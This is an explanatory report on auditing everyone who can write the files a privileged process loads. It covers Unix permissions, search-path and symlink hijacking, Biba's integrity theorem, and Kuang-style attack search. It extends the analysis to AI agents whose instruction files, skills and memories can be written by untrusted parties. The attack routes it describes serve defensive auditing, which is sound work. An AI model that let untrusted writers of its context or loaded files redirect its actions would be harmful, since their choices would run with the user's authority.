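# The load-time trusted computing base: every writer of every file a privileged process loads

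## What a program loads and who can change it

A company's server runs a backup program every night. The program has full administrator rights because it must read every file on the machine. When it starts, it reads a settings file that lists the directories to copy, where to put them, and a command to run beforehand. A junior technician maintains the list of directories and can therefore edit the file.

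The technician has no administrator rights, but any command they add to the backup program's settings file will run with those rights the next night. Removing the command option would help only partly, because the technician could still add the directory with everyone's private mail to the backup and send the copies to a folder that any user can open. Neither attack needs a bug in the program, which follows its settings as its developers intended.

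A program with special permissions deserves no more trust than the least trusted party that can write anything it loads or put something in a place it searches. Judging such a program requires finding every file it loads and every party that can change one of those files.

The claim comes from operating systems research. Formal versions of it give parties and files an integrity level, a label for how far the system's owners trust them not to cause improper changes. The same issue arises for AI agents, which act on text that software gathers from many files.

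### Processes, permissions and directories

A *process* is a running program together with the permissions that the system gives it. Its *authority* is everything those permissions allow, such as reading and writing files, starting other programs and sending data over the network. On Unix-like systems, including Linux, authority depends mostly on identity. Every process has a user number, and every file has an owner and a group. GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits*, part of the manual for the standard Linux command-line tools, lists permissions to read, write and execute a file, which the system grants separately to the owner, to members of the group and to everyone else.

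When a process tries to access a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the process's user owns the file, then whether one of the process's groups matches the file's group. It applies the permissions for the first match, or those for everyone else if neither matches, according to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. On a traditional Unix system, the administrator account, *root*, bypasses these checks. A process usually runs as the user who starts it, but a program file marked set-user-ID runs as the file's owner. If root owns such a file, an ordinary user can start a process with root's authority.

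The backup program has more authority than it needs. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege.

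Linux can apply the principle of least privilege here because it splits root's powers into separate "capabilities". According to the Linux man-pages, one capability lets a process read any ordinary file and look inside any directory, but not overwrite anything. A backup program with only that special power could still make its copies, but a command in its settings could no longer replace the system's own programs. The command might still read everyone's mail, and the technician could still edit the settings. Least privilege limits what a writer can do through a process, but doesn't reduce the number of writers.

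Shortening that list is harder than it looks because of how Unix treats directories. Suppose an administrator makes root the owner of the settings file and lets nobody else write to it. The technician can no longer edit the file but still has write permission on its directory, which GNU defines as permission to create and remove files there. A directory is in effect a list of names, each of which leads to a file. Deleting a file changes the directory's list without touching the file's contents, so the file's own permissions don't protect its name.

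The technician copies the settings file, edits the copy, deletes the original and puts the edited copy in its place under the old name. At night the backup program opens `/etc/backup/backup.conf`. The kernel looks up `etc` in the root directory, `backup` in `etc`, and `backup.conf` in `backup`. It does not check whether this is the same file that had that name yesterday. The replacement probably has a different owner, which the backup program could check, but a program without such a check will read the replacement.

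On Unix, the "sticky bit" partly protects shared directories. When it is set on a directory, ordinary users can remove or rename a file there only if they own the file or the directory. Systems commonly set it on `/tmp`, where every user may store temporary files. It does not stop a user from creating a file under an unused name.

### Search paths and the things a program loads

Free names matter because programs often ask for something by a short name and let the system look for it in several places. The ordered list of places is called a *search path*, and the system usually uses the first match. For example, when someone types `make` at a Unix command line, the system goes through the directories listed in the PATH setting until it finds a program with that name.

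*CWE-427*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers search paths that include a location where unintended users can write. The listed cases include an encryption package that looked for its configuration files under a Windows directory that might be open to every user, and a product that searched `/tmp` first for modules. Sometimes the risky location is added by accident. On some Unix systems, an empty entry in PATH means the current directory, so a script that inserts an empty value into PATH adds whatever directory the user is in.

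In these cases the attacker writes to a location on the search path without changing the path itself. MITRE has a separate entry for attackers who can change the path. Either ability lets an attacker control what the program loads.

A search path can also extend beyond the machine. According to MITRE, in February 2021 a researcher collected the names of companies' private software packages from public source code and uploaded new packages under the same names to public registries. The affected companies' installation tools searched the public registry before the internal one, so they downloaded and ran the researcher's code. Although the companies had reserved their internal registries for their own developers, their tools accepted packages from anyone who could upload to the public one.

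Loading therefore covers much more than the program file. A typical program also loads *libraries*, which are files of code that many programs share. A startup script may launch the program and set the conditions under which it runs. The program reads settings from files and from the environment variables that its parent process passes to it, and one of those variables can change where the system looks for libraries. Many programs also accept *plug-ins*, add-ons that the program loads if it finds them in a certain folder. Plug-ins make it convenient to add features without changing the main program. *Minimizing the TCB*, a USENIX conference abstract, criticizes extensible, modular code because it tends to enlarge the part of the system on which an application's security depends.

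### The trusted computing base

The standard name for that part of the system is the *trusted computing base*, or TCB. The glossary of the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's (1985) criteria for rating the security of computer systems, defines it as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy. These mechanisms include hardware, firmware and software. A security policy is the set of rules by which an organisation protects its information.

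The Orange Book also requires designers to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on trusting anything outside it. By this test, the backup program belongs inside the TCB, because a process with root's authority can overwrite the files on which every other protection relies.

The definition also covers settings. According to the Department of Defense, a TCB's ability to enforce the policy depends only on the mechanisms inside it and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's security clearance. The backup server doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who is not an administrator enters some of its parameters. Even C1, the lowest passing class, required a TCB to protect its code and data structures from tampering.

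AIX is IBM's version of Unix. IBM's *Trusted AIX programming* counts the kernel, the device drivers, all trusted programs and every file that those programs use in making security decisions as part of the trusted computing base (TCB). IBM's *Protection of the Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* gives the file of users' protected passwords as an example of such data. It also identifies the system initialization files, the scripts that run when the machine starts, as needing special protection.

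The *Trusted Computing Base Overview* in the older AIX Version 4.3 System Management Guide gives a model for a configuration file that root and an administrative group may write and everyone else may only read. The administrative group has no members. In a related example, users change the network configuration through a command that runs with such a group's permissions, and only root, the members of another group and a user called john may run it. John can therefore change the network files even though he isn't listed in their permissions.

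AIX also has a command, `tcbck`, that compares the owners and permissions of trusted files with a stored list. The check is unreliable if an intruder has altered the list that `tcbck` loads, so IBM's *Checking the TCB* advises administrators to keep a read-only copy offline and restore it before each check.

IBM's wording covers data that trusted programs use "in making security decisions", which leaves a gap. A list of directories to back up doesn't obviously qualify, although it influences a process that can read everything. To close this gap, this report defines the *load set* of a process as all the files and other content that it takes in and that can influence its behaviour, including the places where it looks and finds nothing. A *writer* is any party that can create, replace or change an item in the load set, directly or through someone else. The load set and its writers together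 make up the *load-time trusted computing base*.

"Load-time trusted computing base" does not appear to be an established term. It combines the Orange Book's trusted computing base with load time, which researchers on program loaders and trusted hardware use to mean the moment when code enters a computer's memory. The combined term also has to cover files read after that moment. A server that rereads its settings every hour depends on whoever can change them while it runs as much as on whoever could change them at launch.

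For the backup program, with the settings file as it first stood and a plug-in folder added, the inventory might look like this:

| What the program takes in | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The program file and the system's shared libraries | root |
| The script that starts it each night | root |
| The settings file | root and the technician |
| The plug-in folder, empty at present | root and everyone in the operators' group |

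The last row is easy to miss because inspecting the files the program opened last night would not reveal a plug-in, but any operator could add one before the next run.

### The parts of an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. An AI *agent* is a model together with a *harness*, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are agents that help programmers. The *context* is the text that the harness gives the model at each step, and *tools* are the actions available to the model, such as reading a file or searching the web.

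Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the basic cycle as two lines:

$$T_i = M(C_i;\mathcal{T}), \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i;\mathcal{E})$$

In round $i$, the model $M$ receives the context $C_i$ and outputs calls $T_i$ to the available tools $\mathcal{T}$. The harness executes those calls in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, for example the user's computer, possibly after asking the user for approval. It then adds the results to the context to form $C_{i+1}$, which the model receives in the next round.

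The harness divides the context into messages and gives each a *message role*, a label that indicates how much priority the model should give the content. OpenAI's five roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google have similar schemes with four roles. The companies train their models to favour instructions in higher roles over those in lower ones.

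Li and colleagues use the term *context source* for each place from which the harness takes content. They describe each source by its content, role and scope. The scope may be everything a user does on the machine, one project or one session. Some sources enter the context only at launch, and others enter it while the agent works.

Many of these sources are files. An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing guidance in plain language. A user can keep one in the home directory for all projects, and a project can have its own. A *memory file* holds notes the agent has saved for later sessions. Li and colleagues use "memory file" for both kinds, but the narrower sense is more useful for tracking who wrote each file.

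A *skill* is a file of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes packaged with scripts. The harness normally shows the model only the skill's name and a short description, and loads the rest once the agent decides to use it. Tools also come with descriptions, and many tools reach the agent through separate programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some agents can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, which starts with a fresh context. A small definition file supplies the subagent's system prompt, the instructions at the top of that context.

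When a developer launches a coding agent in a project folder, the harness might begin with the vendor's built-in system prompt. It then reads the instruction file in the developer's home directory, followed by the project's own, which might include an instruction to run all the tests before finalizing any change. It adds the names and descriptions of the installed skills and the descriptions of the tools. Some harnesses also include the latest commit messages and a list of the project's folders.

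The developer then types a request to fix a failing test, and the harness adds it to the context in the user role. The model outputs a call to the tool that runs the tests. The harness runs them with the developer's permissions, unless somebody has set narrower ones, and adds the output to the context in the tool role. In the next round, the model's input includes the error message along with everything else, and the model outputs a call to open the file where the fault seems to be.

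## The formal argument that the least trusted writer sets the limit

The claim that a process deserves no more trust than its least trusted writer contains two ideas. First, that writer limits how much the process should be trusted. If the company would not let the technician decide which files to delete from the server, it has no reason to rely on a process that the technician can direct to delete them. Second, the writer may gain the ability to do anything the process can do that the writer is not authorized to do.

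A process can deserve little trust and still give its writers no extra authority. If the backup program ran under the technician's own account, it would deserve no more trust than before, but the technician would gain nothing by editing its settings, because the program could do only what the technician already could. Conversely, a senior administrator whom the company trusts completely might keep the settings file in a shared folder but have no account on the server. Write access to that file would then give them root's authority over a machine they couldn't otherwise use.

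A low limit matters much more because ordinary operating systems don't reduce the process's permissions to match it. According to Purdue University's *Operating System Access Control*, a process running a planted program has the privileges of whoever runs it. In *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control*, Mao, Li and colleagues trace the weakness to an assumption that a single party is responsible for each request. When one user runs a program that another user controls, both can influence the process's requests. If the process then reads a data file, everyone who controls that file may also influence those requests, unless the program handles malicious content correctly.

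### A formula for the writer's gain

Let $A(x)$ be the set of actions that the system permits to a party or process $x$. The most that a writer $w$ can gain from a process $p$ is everything in the process's authority that is missing from the writer's own:

$$G_{\max}(w,p)=A(p)\setminus A(w)$$

For the backup program, $A(p)$ is root's authority, so the technician may gain almost all the authority that an ordinary account lacks. Applying least privilege reduces $A(p)$, and therefore the gain, but does not change the limit set by the least trusted writer.

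Mao and colleagues propose an enforcement rule under which the gain disappears. The system keeps a set $W(p)$ of all the parties that may have influenced a process, including the user who started it, and allows a request only if every one of them could have made it. The process is then left with

$$A_{\mathrm{joint}}(p)=\bigcap_{w\in W(p)}A(w)$$

Each writer can already take every action in this intersection, so $A_{\mathrm{joint}}(p)\setminus A(w)$ is empty for all of them. In one of their examples, a process influenced by both users 1 and 2 tries to change a file that only users 1 and 3 may write. Ordinary Linux would allow the change if the process ran as user 1. Their rule forbids it because user 2 might have caused it. They don't state the formula for the gain, but it follows from comparing their rule with ordinary systems.

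### Biba's integrity levels

K. J. Biba put this limit in mathematical form in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Until then, military computer security had mostly concerned leaks. Biba illustrated a different problem with a database of interstate transport routes. Nearly everyone should be able to read it, because many unimportant programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. A secrecy label can't express both requirements.

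In this model, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. Somebody outside the model must decide whether that behaviour is good. Sabotage may be direct, such as overwriting a program, or indirect, such as supplying data or code that the program later uses. Biba compared direct sabotage to attacking a person with a knife and indirect sabotage to poisoning their food. Preventing indirect sabotage requires controlling who writes the files a program loads, as well as protecting the program itself.

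Each party, process and file has an *integrity level* consisting of a class and a set of compartments. The classes run from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret, according to how much damage sabotage could do. The compartments are areas of work, such as logistics or budget control. One level is less than or equal to another if its class is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments. This is a *partial order*, meaning that some pairs of levels, such as Secret with logistics and Secret with budget control, have no ranking.

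The model has three relations:

- A process *observes* a file when it tests the file's information in a way that can change what the process does next. Executing a file counts as observing it, because the process gets its instructions from there.
- A process *modifies* a file when it changes the file so that a later observation could turn out differently.
- A process *invokes* another process when it asks it for a service. Biba treats this as a special case of modification, since the request changes the state of the process that receives it.

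Three axioms constrain these relations under the *low-water mark* policy. In them, $\ell(x)$ is the level of $x$, and $\min$ is the greatest lower bound, the highest level less than or equal to all those listed.

**A3.1.** When process $s$ observes file $o$, its level becomes $\ell'(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\ell(o)\}$.

**A3.2.** If $s$ modifies $o$, then $\ell(o)\le\ell(s)$.

**A3.3.** If $s_1$ invokes $s_2$, then $\ell(s_2)\le\ell(s_1)$.

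A process may read any file, but reading a lower-level file lowers the process to that file's level, and it can modify only files at or below its current level. The third axiom stops a low-level process from causing damage through a higher-level one. Unix allows a low-level process to use a higher-level one in this way every time an ordinary user starts a set-user-ID program owned by root.

### The theorem and its proof

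Influence can travel through several processes. An *information transfer path* is a sequence of files $o_1,\dots,o_{n+1}$ and a sequence of processes $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in which each $s_i$ observes $o_i$ and modifies $o_{i+1}$. Theorem T3.1 says that if such a path exists under the low-water mark policy, then

$$\ell(o_{n+1})\le\ell(o_1)$$

In other words, nothing in a file can influence a file at a higher level, however many processes pass it along. Biba's proof assumes that each access finishes before the next begins, that every access on the path succeeds, and that each process observes before it modifies. File levels stay fixed under this policy. The proof is easiest to follow one link at a time:

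1. Process $s_i$ observes $o_i$. By A3.1, its new level is a lower bound of two levels, one of which is $\ell(o_i)$. Therefore $\ell'(s_i)\le\ell(o_i)$.
2. Before it modifies $o_{i+1}$, the process may observe other files. Observing never raises a level, so its level at the time of writing, $\ell^{*}(s_i)$, satisfies $\ell^{*}(s_i)\le\ell'(s_i)$.
3. The modification succeeds, so by A3.2, $\ell(o_{i+1})\le\ell^{*}(s_i)$.
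4. Together these give $\ell(o_{i+1})\le\ell(o_i)$. The same holds for every link, so $\ell(o_{n+1})\le\ell(o_n)\le\dots\le\ell(o_1)$.

The backup server has no such labels, but it is easy to add them on paper. Suppose the levels are High for administrators, Medium for operators and Low for the technician, and each file takes the level of its lowest writer. The backup program starts at High and loads four files:

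| File loaded | Who can write it | File's level | Program's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start script | root | High | High |
| Shared library | root | High | High |
| Plug-in | root and operators | Medium | Medium |
| Settings file | root and the technician | Low | Low |

The program would end at Low whatever order it loaded the files in, but the order affects what it can do before then. If the program keeps a High catalogue of past backups, it can update the catalogue before it loads the plug-in but not afterwards. On an ordinary Unix system, it would keep running as root and write the catalogue with the technician's settings in force. The technician could then influence a restore program that later trusted the catalogue, even if that program never read the settings file.

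### Two writers can pull a process below both of them

When the levels are High, Medium and Low, one writer is always the least trusted or tied for least trusted. When the levels are only partially ordered, a process can end up at a level below every writer's. Suppose a payroll clerk has the level Secret with the payroll compartment, and a dispatcher has Secret with logistics. A process starts at Secret with both compartments and reads a file from each of them. Reading the clerk's file removes logistics from the process's level, and reading the dispatcher's file removes payroll, which leaves the process at Secret with no compartments.

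The process may now modify neither payroll files nor logistics files, although the clerk alone could have modified the first and the dispatcher alone the second. This is reasonable because the dispatcher might have influenced any change the process makes to payroll, and the clerk any change it makes to logistics. "The least trusted writer" is therefore shorthand for the greatest lower bound of all the writers' levels, which may be lower than every writer's own level.

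Mao and colleagues get the same effect with simpler labels. They label each process or file with the set of parties that may have influenced it, and a larger set means a lower level. Root doesn't appear in the sets, and the label "net" stands for anyone who can reach the machine over the network. If a process reads one file that user 1 has influenced and another that user 2 has influenced, it is labelled with both users and has a lower level than either file.

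The general formula for the ceiling follows from the axioms. Let $L(p)$ be the load set of process $p$ and $W(o)$ the writers of item $o$. Then

$$c(p)=\min\big(\{\ell(p)\}\cup\{\ell(w): o\in L(p),\ w\in W(o)\}\big)$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the level the process starts with. On a system that enforces A3.2, the label on a file already summarises its writers, since nobody below that level can modify the file. Ordinary systems have no such labels, so an auditor must work out $W(o)$ from permissions, as the next section describes. The set has to include indirect writers, because an information transfer path can start several processes away from the file.

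The set of writers must also include anyone who can change which file a name leads to. Biba treated a file's full name as a list of directory names and pointed out that redirecting any one of them could be sabotage, so no file may have a higher integrity level than the directory that holds it. Mao and colleagues give directories no integrity level because they consider programs unlikely to be harmed by reading them. Their rules still catch a substituted file, which carries its creator's label. But if someone deletes a settings file and the program falls back on weaker defaults, the program keeps its level because it has read nothing with a low label. Biba's treatment is therefore safer for an audit.

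### Stricter, looser and unenforced versions

Biba described several other policies. They differ mainly in what happens when a process reads a file below its own level or tries to write one above it:

| Policy | Reading a lower file | Writing a higher file |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Allowed, and the process falls | Refused |
| Strict integrity | Refused | Refused |
| Ring | Allowed, and the process keeps its level | Refused |
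| Low-water mark for files | Allowed, and the process falls | Allowed, and the file falls |
| Current corruption level | Allowed, and a record falls | Allowed, and a record falls |

The *strict integrity* policy replaces A3.1 with the rule that a process may observe a file only if $\ell(s)\le\ell(o)$. The theorem still holds, and its proof is shorter because each link gives $\ell(o_{i+1})\le\ell(s_i)\le\ell(o_i)$. The backup program could not open the technician's settings file and would presumably fail until an administrator took it over. Biba recommended this policy because it offered the greatest practicable protection and its rule was relatively easy to understand, but conceded that it might be too cumbersome for some environments.

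Of Biba's policies, the *ring* policy, named after a protection mechanism in the hardware of the Multics operating system, is closest to how a root process behaves on Unix. The process can read data at any integrity level without lowering its own, so the program has to check what it reads. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's policies, explains that the ring policy assumes programs process their inputs correctly, while the low-water mark policies assume that bad inputs may contaminate them.

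Another set of slides, the University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), mistakenly lists the same information flow result for the ring policy as for the low-water mark. Under the ring rules, a High process can read a Low settings file and then write a High catalogue, which is a path the theorem excludes. Biba claimed no such result for the ring policy and wrote that it gives no explicit protection against indirect threats.

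An audit of writers most resembles the *current corruption level*, which Biba offered as a measurement for environments where enforcement would be impractical. Each process $s$ and file $o$ carries a value $cl$, which the system updates without blocking any access. When $s$ observes $o$, the system sets $cl'(s)=\min\{cl(s),cl(o)\}$, and when $s$ modifies $o$, it sets $cl'(o)=\min\{cl(s),cl(o)\}$. A file's value is therefore the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. Biba said plainly that this approach only gives notice of a compromise after it has happened.

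The corruption level changes only when somebody actually reads or writes, so if the technician has never touched the settings file, the file's value is still High. An audit based on permissions rates it Low because the technician could edit it. However, such an audit misses former writers. If an operator edited a startup script last year and has since lost access, the current permissions no longer list the operator, but the edit is still in the script and the corruption level would reflect it. A thorough audit needs both the permissions and the history.

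### Where the bound is loose

The ceiling describes the worst case. If the technician is always honest and careful, the backup program will behave perfectly. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) describes a Linux add-on based on the low-water mark and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a program that still works properly after reading low-integrity data from one that the data has compromised, so it demotes both.

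A high ceiling also doesn't establish that a process is safe. According to the Purdue University slides, a program can produce bad data without having read any bad data, whereas it can't leak a secret it has never read. A backup program whose files only root can write may still have a bug that destroys the backups. The theorem takes the levels as given, so if the company wrongly rates an operator as High, the mistake will carry through every later step.

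Reading a file is also a crude sign of being influenced by it. A backup program reads every file on the machine to copy it, so under A3.1 a single Low file in someone's home folder would lower the program to Low, no matter who wrote its settings. Biba's definition of observing requires that the information can change what the process does, but a kernel can detect only that a read took place. Shankar notes in *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications* that Biba's approach makes a trusted process depend on any resource it reads, but many trusted programs must accept some untrusted input to function. The load set is more useful than the set of all files read because it leaves out content that merely passes through the program. However, somebody has to judge which content can influence the program, and a file that the program only copies can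 still take control of it if the copying code has a bug.

The gain formula loosens too when the writer controls only a narrow field. Let $R(w,p)\subseteq A(p)$ be the actions that $w$ can bring about through $p$ by changing what it loads. The actual gain is

$$G(w,p)=R(w,p)\setminus A(w)\ \subseteq\ G_{\max}(w,p)$$

If the settings file can specify a command to run, $R(w,p)$ is all of the program's authority. If the technician can instead set only the number of days to keep old copies, and the program accepts whole numbers from 1 to 90, the technician can choose among 90 behaviours, most of them harmless. Setting the number to 1 would still delete almost every old backup.

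Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of integrity* (2014) defines "contamination" as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. This amount is a poor guide to the damage. A choice among 90 equally likely values carries about 6.5 bits and an on-off switch carries one, but the switch matters more if it turns off encryption for all the backups. An auditor therefore still has to check what each setting does.

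A trusted check between the writer and the process can raise the limit. Clark and Wilson proposed such a model for commercial data in 1987. According to the University of Illinois slides, the model separates *constrained* data, which must satisfy stated conditions, from *unconstrained* data, such as numbers typed at a keyboard. In a bank, one condition might be that today's balance equals yesterday's plus deposits minus withdrawals. Only certified procedures may change constrained data. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either reject each possible value or turn it into valid constrained data. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

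In Biba's model, a trusted party has to examine untrusted data before raising its level. Clark and Wilson instead have the trusted party certify the upgrading method, which can then be used on any amount of data. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a related rule, under which a piece of an AI agent's stored memory gains authority only if at least two independent parties support it.

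For the backup program, a checker could reject any settings file that contains a command or names a directory outside the company's project folders. The technician could still choose among the project folders, but could no longer reach anyone's mail. The company would still have to trust the checker's writers, because the checker is itself a program with a load set, and anyone who can edit its list of permitted folders can remove the restriction. A checker can reasonably be expected to account for every possible value of a list of folders, but hardly any checker could do so for a plug-in, which may contain any code at all.

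The last case is a change that the process never loads. The technician might edit a settings file that the program stopped using two versions ago, and then $R(w,p)$ is empty for that file. The theorem requires an observation at every link of a path, so this file gives the technician no path to the process. An auditor should apply this exemption carefully, because a server that reads its settings only at startup will load the change when it next restarts, and an update may bring an abandoned file back into use.

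### Levels that only fall

Biba wrote that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Since A3.1 can only lower a process's level, the set of files that the process may modify can shrink with every read. A process that reads something at a low level can lose the ability to write a file it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this "self-revocation" in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. The version that also lowers files is worse, because careless behaviour eventually brings every process and file to the lowest level. It also makes improper changes visible without preventing them.

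Biba himself preferred strict integrity, where a refused read leaves the process at its old level. Later designers tried to keep the low-water mark while softening its effects. Mao and colleagues reply that the whole system doesn't sink, even though no individual process ever rises, because the first process on a Linux machine stays at the highest level and keeps starting new processes to replace old ones. This answers the concern about the whole system but doesn't help a long-running program that has locked itself out.

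Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* handles that program by moving the failure to the point where it opens the file. If reading a low file would later block a write the process depends on, the system refuses to open the file. Programs can usually cope with a file that won't open, but few developers expect a program to lose write permission halfway through a job. In effect, the system applies strict integrity when the low-water mark would revoke a write the process needs, and the low-water mark the rest of the time.

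Another reply is to exempt chosen programs from demotion. Fraser exempts the program that records system messages and the one through which administrators log in remotely, because both must take in low data and act at the high level. He accepts the risk that an attacker who takes over an exempt program can harm everything at the high level. Each exemption applies the ring policy to one program and rests on the same assumption, that the program handles bad input correctly.

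A process can also have another process read risky data for it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an AI agent can start a subagent that reads untrusted data and writes a message. The outer agent can forward the message without reading it, and so keeps its own level. This works only if the outer agent doesn't need to know what the message contains. For content that an agent does keep and use, *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the old rule unchanged, giving any memory derived from several sources the lowest authority among them.

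An audit of writers enforces nothing, so it locks nobody out, but it has a milder form of the same problem. If every program on a machine loads something that a Low party can write, every ceiling is Low, and the ranking no longer helps an administrator decide what to fix first. The administrator can still compare what a Low writer would gain, which is control of the server from the backup program's settings but only a few saved scores from a game's settings.

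## How to find every party able to change what a program loads

An auditor has to use permissions, group lists and search paths to assemble $W(o)$, the set of writers of each item $o$ that a process loads.

The list of parties starts with every user the file's permissions allow to write to it, including every member of a group with write access. It always includes root and the file's owner, because the owner can change permissions that forbid writing.

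### Anyone who can redirect the name

The technician who swapped the backup program's settings file needed only write permission on its directory. Chari, Halevi and Venema (2010), in *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, give such people a name. A *manipulator* of a pathname is any user who owns, or may write in, any directory that the system visits while following that pathname to a file. Their examples use these directories:

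| Directory | Owner | Who else may write in it, apart from root |
|---|---|---|
| `/` | root | nobody |
| `/etc` | root | nobody |
| `/home` | root | nobody |
| `/home/joe` | joe | nobody |
| `/tmp` | root | everyone, with the sticky bit set |
| `/tmp/amanda` | root | nobody |

To find `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, the system visits `/` and `/etc`, so root is the only manipulator. The path to `/home/joe/mbox` passes through joe's directory, so joe is a manipulator too. The path to `/tmp/amanda/foo` passes through `/tmp`, so every user on the machine is a manipulator.

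That last result holds even though root owns `/tmp/amanda`, nobody else may write in it, and the sticky bit stops other users from removing it. Before root creates the directory, another user can create `/tmp/amanda` as a *symbolic link*, a special file that redirects the lookup to another path. If the link points to `/etc`, a program that opens `/tmp/amanda/foo` gets `/etc/foo` instead.

The sticky bit also lets users move other users' files into `/tmp`. Someone who can write to another directory can move a root-owned file from there to an unused name in `/tmp`. Root's ownership of something in `/tmp` therefore doesn't prove that root put it there.

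Links can also give one file several sets of manipulators. If joe links `/home/joe/link1` to `/etc/passwd`, a program that opens the link reads the accounts file, but joe can point the link at another file. An auditor therefore has to follow the exact name that the program uses.

A program can partly defend itself by refusing a settings file that the wrong user owns. Baldwin (1987), in *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security*, describes a way around this check, which works because moving a file within a disk partition doesn't change its owner. An attacker who can write to the settings directory can look for another file on the partition that root owns but the attacker can edit, such as a carelessly shared log. They then fill it with their own settings and move it into place.

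A group with no members can still be dangerous, because a program file marked set-group-ID runs with its group's permissions no matter who starts it. Since nobody can anticipate every way a process could gain a group's permissions, Chari and colleagues treat any directory that a group can write to as unsafe.

### Names that lead nowhere yet

Suppose the script that starts the backup program runs a tool called `compress`, and the search path lists `/opt/tools/bin`, `/usr/local/bin` and `/usr/bin`. The system finds the tool in the third directory. Everyone who could create a file called `compress` in either of the first two directories is also a writer, because the system would run their file instead of the real one.

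More generally, let the search path be $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and let the first match for the name $f$ be in $d_k$. Write $C(d_i,f)$ for the parties able to create $f$ in $d_i$, and $E(d_k/f)$ for those able to edit or replace the match. The writers are then

$$W=E(d_k/f)\ \cup\ \bigcup_{i<k} C(d_i,f)$$

If the system finds no match, $E$ drops out and the union runs over all $n$ directories. If a listed directory doesn't exist, anyone who can create it belongs in $C$. Directories after the match matter only if somebody removes the match, perhaps by uninstalling a package, because the search then continues into them.

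Missing files matter even without a search path. Many programs look for an optional settings file under a fixed name and run without it if it's missing. Under one rule in Baldwin's *Kuang*, a paper on a program that searches Unix machines for such weaknesses, an attacker can take over a user's account by replacing the user's `.login` file, but only if that file exists. Baldwin notes that this condition is too strict. The command interpreter will also run the commands in a newly created `.login`.

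To catch these cases, an auditor has to record failed lookups too. Even then, the record covers only lookups made during the test, and a program might look for some files only after a crash or on the first day of the month.

### Anyone who can become a writer

Suppose only root and joe have permission to change a settings file, but a colleague can edit the commands that run whenever joe logs in. The colleague can add a command that changes the settings file, and it will run with joe's permissions at the next login. The colleague is therefore also a writer of the settings file, despite having no permission on the file or on any directory leading to it.

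Finding such people means asking the original question again about joe's own processes. It may then turn out that somebody else can take over the colleague. Let $W_0$ be the writers found so far and repeat:

$$W_{i+1}=W_i\cup\{x : x \text{ can take over some } w\in W_i\}$$

The set is complete when a round adds nobody. Mathematicians call this operation *transitive closure*. It always ends because a machine has a finite number of accounts and each round before the last adds at least one.

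An attacker can also get a privileged program to write to a file without taking over an account. Chari and colleagues give the example of a mail program that runs as root and appends each message to a file in `/var/mail`, where users may create files. If an attacker makes `/var/mail/root` a link to `/etc/passwd`, the program appends the next message for root to the list of accounts. They propose a stricter way of opening files. Without one, an auditor has to count anyone who can redirect a privileged program's output into a file as one of that file's writers.

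### How Kuang automates the search

Baldwin wrote two versions of Kuang at MIT in the 1980s. The simpler one, SU-Kuang, tests whether someone with given group memberships could become root. U-Kuang, the subject of Baldwin's thesis, finds every privilege each user could obtain.

U-Kuang finds the load sets by simulating the machine from power-up to shutdown. It starts from the fact that a Unix machine first runs `init` with root's authority. `init` runs the commands in `/etc/rc`, so U-Kuang reads the examined machine's copy of that file to find which programs start next. New processes inherit their parent's authority unless something changes it. The simulation continues through the background services and every user's login.

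For each simulated process, U-Kuang records its privileges, the search paths and settings that determine how it resolves names, and its pending actions. U-Kuang can read command scripts directly, but Baldwin had to describe the behaviour of compiled programs by hand. The simulation ignores timing, so it treats a scheduler that runs all year as a program that runs once and does everything on its schedule.

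At each step U-Kuang lists the *controlling files*, Baldwin's term for any file, directory, table or program that an attacker could use to gain the process's privileges. The list includes every directory searched before the match. U-Kuang then applies rules about attackers' methods to find who could change each controlling file, and takes the transitive closure. The rules come down to roughly the following:

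| Goal | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Control a process | Change a file it loads, or create one it looks for |
| Change a file | Act as its owner, act for a group that may write it, or replace it through a directory on its path |
| Act as a user | Control any process that runs as that user |
| Act for a group | Act as any member, or change the file that lists the members |

Both versions search backwards from what an attacker wants. Adapted to finding the writers of one program, the search looks like this:

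```
to_do = [control the program]
seen  = empty set
while to_do is not empty:
    goal = remove one item from to_do
    if goal is in seen: continue
    add goal to seen
    for each way to achieve goal on this machine:
        add what it requires to to_do
writers = every user x for whom "act as x" is in seen
```

The check against `seen` keeps the search from going round in circles when two users can take over each other.

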